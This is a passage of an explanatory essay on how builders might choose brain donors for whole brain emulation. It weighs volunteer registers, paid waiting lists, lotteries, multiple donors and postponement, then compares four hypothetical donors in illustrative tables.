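Feygin and colleagues mostly write as if the donor would survive the scan. They promise donors lifelong support, and worry that donors would be embarrassed to live with a copy that knows all their secrets. They would also seek consent from close relatives, whose private lives the emulation would remember too. If the scan were destructive, only the relatives would be left to live with a copy that knows their secrets.

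Losing healthy volunteers would damage the plan more. A dying patient might not live long enough to complete the training, or might be too ill to take part. Requiring expertise in AI would leave almost no candidates. If one in a thousand of Oregon's roughly 35 suitable cancer patients a year had that expertise, the state would have one such candidate every 29 years.

A register of volunteers could save part of the plan. Healthy people would apply, take the tests and train years in advance, and builders would scan only those who later developed a fatal illness that left the brain intact. If this happened to one registered person in 2,000 each year, a register of 10,000 would provide about five donors a year. Builders would also have records of each donor in good health to compare with the emulation. However, nobody could predict when a donor with a particular skill would become available,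 and builders would have to make sure that their hopes for a scan never influenced anyone's medical care.

### Other ways to choose

The rule closest to existing practice is to accept people who ask and can pay. In 2018, about 25 people had paid a refundable $10,000 deposit to join Nectome's waiting list, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation*. The company has since changed its terms. In the discussion below *Less Dead*, a post by a Nectome founder, it says clients must be terminally ill and able to reach Oregon. The initial market price is $250,000, and one commenter was considering an advance purchase for $100,000. Nobody had yet been through the procedure.

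Nectome sells brain preservation, not emulation, but its clients' brains could be the ones available to copy later. These clients would be richer than average, probably older, and unusually hopeful about technology. Another commenter wanted to sign up only after a few others had, and if that attitude is common, the first clients will be even more unusual. Their payments would fund the work, but ability to pay is unrelated to whether someone's brain or character is suitable. Econlib's reviewer expects employers who later paid for copies to favour the most "robot-like" people, who work hard, have little personal life and never complain.

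Builders could instead choose the people who would gain most medically. Nobody seems to have proposed this as a general rule for emulation, but Hayworth's imagined patient with early Alzheimer's disease and Minerva and Sandberg's discussion of Thomas Donaldson both start from a patient's need. The rule works well for a young person dying of leukaemia, who has many years to lose and a healthy brain, but badly for someone whose brain is failing, because the patient's need then grows as the brain becomes less suitable to copy.

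A lottery among qualified volunteers also appears to have no advocate in the literature on emulation, though doctors have debated using one for scarce treatments. In the early 1960s a committee in Seattle decided which kidney patients would receive dialysis, and considered their jobs, families and churchgoing. The ethicist James Childress argued in 1970 that chance should decide among medically suitable patients, since nobody is competent to rank the worth of human lives. A lottery for donors would stop a powerful applicant from arranging to be chosen. But Childress was writing about a benefit to patients, whereas the choice of a donor for mass copying affects everyone who deals with the copies. A lottery could be relied on to choose a suitable donor only if the entry test excluded unsuitable volunteers.

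Feygin and colleagues hope to upload several people from different cultures in the first round. They think the public would accept such emulations more easily, and that the donors could support one another. Several donors would also help builders tell a fault in one brain from a fault in the software. However, recruiting several donors may not be enough to keep the group balanced. The Human Genome Project recruited about 20 volunteers through an advertisement in Buffalo, New York, yet roughly 70 per cent of its reference sequence came from one man.

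Whether several donors would be safer than one depends on how much harm a single dangerous emulation could do. Suppose each donor who passes the screening has a 2 per cent chance of producing a dangerous emulation, independently of the others. With five donors, the chance of at least one dangerous emulation is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent, so one donor is safer if a single emulation could cause a catastrophe. If the other emulations could restrain a dangerous minority, a catastrophe would require at least three dangerous emulations, and the chance of that is about 1 in 13,000, compared with 2 per cent for a single donor. The true figure for five donors would be higher than 1 in 13,000, because people who passed the same tests might share whatever the tests had missed.

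Projects that don't need to destroy a brain can use many donors without these worries. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford University plans to record about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, about 140 hours each, and train an AI model on the results. The model will not be an emulation, because the scanners cannot record individual synapses.

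The last option is to postpone choosing a donor. Bradley and Saad would delay emulations and other AI systems that deserve moral consideration until people have resolved the ethical problems of aligning them. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the research could reveal how the brain's algorithms work and so help someone build a dangerous AI, but says that racing to finish an emulation might make sense if another group had already discovered those algorithms.

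Waiting would harm people who are dying now, but preserving their brains could reduce that harm. A brain stored this year might still be usable after builders have practised on animals for decades. Nectome plans to invest a hundred times the current yearly storage cost for each client, so that returns of 1 per cent above inflation would pay for storage indefinitely. If enough people were preserved, later builders could choose among them with far better knowledge of what makes a good source. The builders could not question the donors, so consent and records would have to be collected before preservation.

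### Four donors compared

Imagine that builders can choose among four people:

- A woman of 30 is dying of a cancer that has not reached her brain.
- A woman of 68 has early Alzheimer's disease but can still make her own decisions.
- A man of 40 has epilepsy caused by one small lesion and is otherwise well. His doctors have recorded his seizures through electrodes in his brain.
- A man of 25 was healthy until he died of chest injuries in a road accident, and technicians reached him six hours later. He had agreed to donate his brain.

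This section assumes that the law permits every scan and that technicians preserve the first three brains within minutes of a planned death. The timing is a large assumption for the cancer patient. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, an essay about a cryonics experiment, describes a 73-year-old man with terminal cancer whose brain was short of oxygen for two days as he died, then spent three hours in the cold before preservation began. Researchers could still identify synapses in samples of his cortex, but the tissue had shrunk severely. Nectome expects nearly everyone who waits for a natural death to suffer profound brain damage before a doctor can declare them dead.

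| Donor | Technical test | Donor's survival | Many working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer outside the brain | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Early Alzheimer's disease | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Epilepsy with one lesion | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Accident, six hours' delay | 4 | 3 | 4 |

For a technical test, builders need to know how the emulation should behave. The man with epilepsy is the best donor because his doctors have recorded electrical activity from inside his brain. A faithful emulation should remember his life, speak normally and have seizures that begin at the lesion. Seizures that began anywhere else would point to a fault in the model. The cancer patient is a close second because her emulation should have no seizures at all, but surgeons would have no medical reason to put electrodes in her brain. The Alzheimer's patient's emulation would be harder to interpret because either her illness or the software could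 cause poor memory.

The accident victim comes last. His six-hour delay far exceeds the limit in Nectome's pig study, although a critic in the discussion of *Less Dead* notes that the study used only five pigs. A delay that long may not destroy everything. Vrselja and colleagues (2019) restored circulation and some synaptic activity in pig brains four hours after death, but saw no sign of the coordinated electrical activity that accompanies consciousness. Even so, builders could not tell which faults in his emulation came from the delay.

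The order changes when the aim is for the donor to survive, because three of the donors would give up some of their remaining life to be scanned. The figures below are invented and assume that a successful emulation would continue the donor's life for 50 good years.

| Donor | Chance of success | Expected years gained | Good years given up | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer outside the brain | 20% | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
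| Early Alzheimer's disease | 12% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Accident, six hours' delay | 2% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Epilepsy with one lesion | 20% | 10 | 35 | −25 |

The man with epilepsy falls from first to last. His brain is as good a source as before, but he has 35 years ahead of him and would be foolish to give them up for a one in five chance. If he were also dying of cancer, he would tie with the woman of 30. The Alzheimer's patient and the accident victim rank close together, and would change places if she had to give up six good years instead of four. The accident victim has nothing left to lose, but his emulation might need so much repair that it would no longer be him. Oxford Martin School's *Would we want to regenerate brains of patients who are clinically dead?* raises the same problem for proposals to regrow damaged brains, which might help the patient or produce a new person.

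If builders want many working copies, the cancer patient moves ahead of the man with epilepsy in their ranking, because her brain has no known fault to pass on. He is second because builders might be able to stop the seizures in one emulation, test it at length and copy only the repaired version. The Alzheimer's patient could supply copies for short tasks that draw on a lifetime's knowledge, especially if operators restarted them from a saved state each time, but her copies would struggle in jobs that required continued learning. The accident victim's copies could be useful without his childhood memories, but they would need a working brain, and repairing damage spread throughout it might take as much trial and error as Emma did.

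Character could reverse this last ranking. If the cancer patient were cruel and the man with epilepsy were kind, he would be the better person to copy a million times. Feygin and colleagues would still reject him and the Alzheimer's patient because their brains do not function normally. The accident victim could not take the required tests. Only the cancer patient could satisfy the medical rules, and she might die before the training ended.
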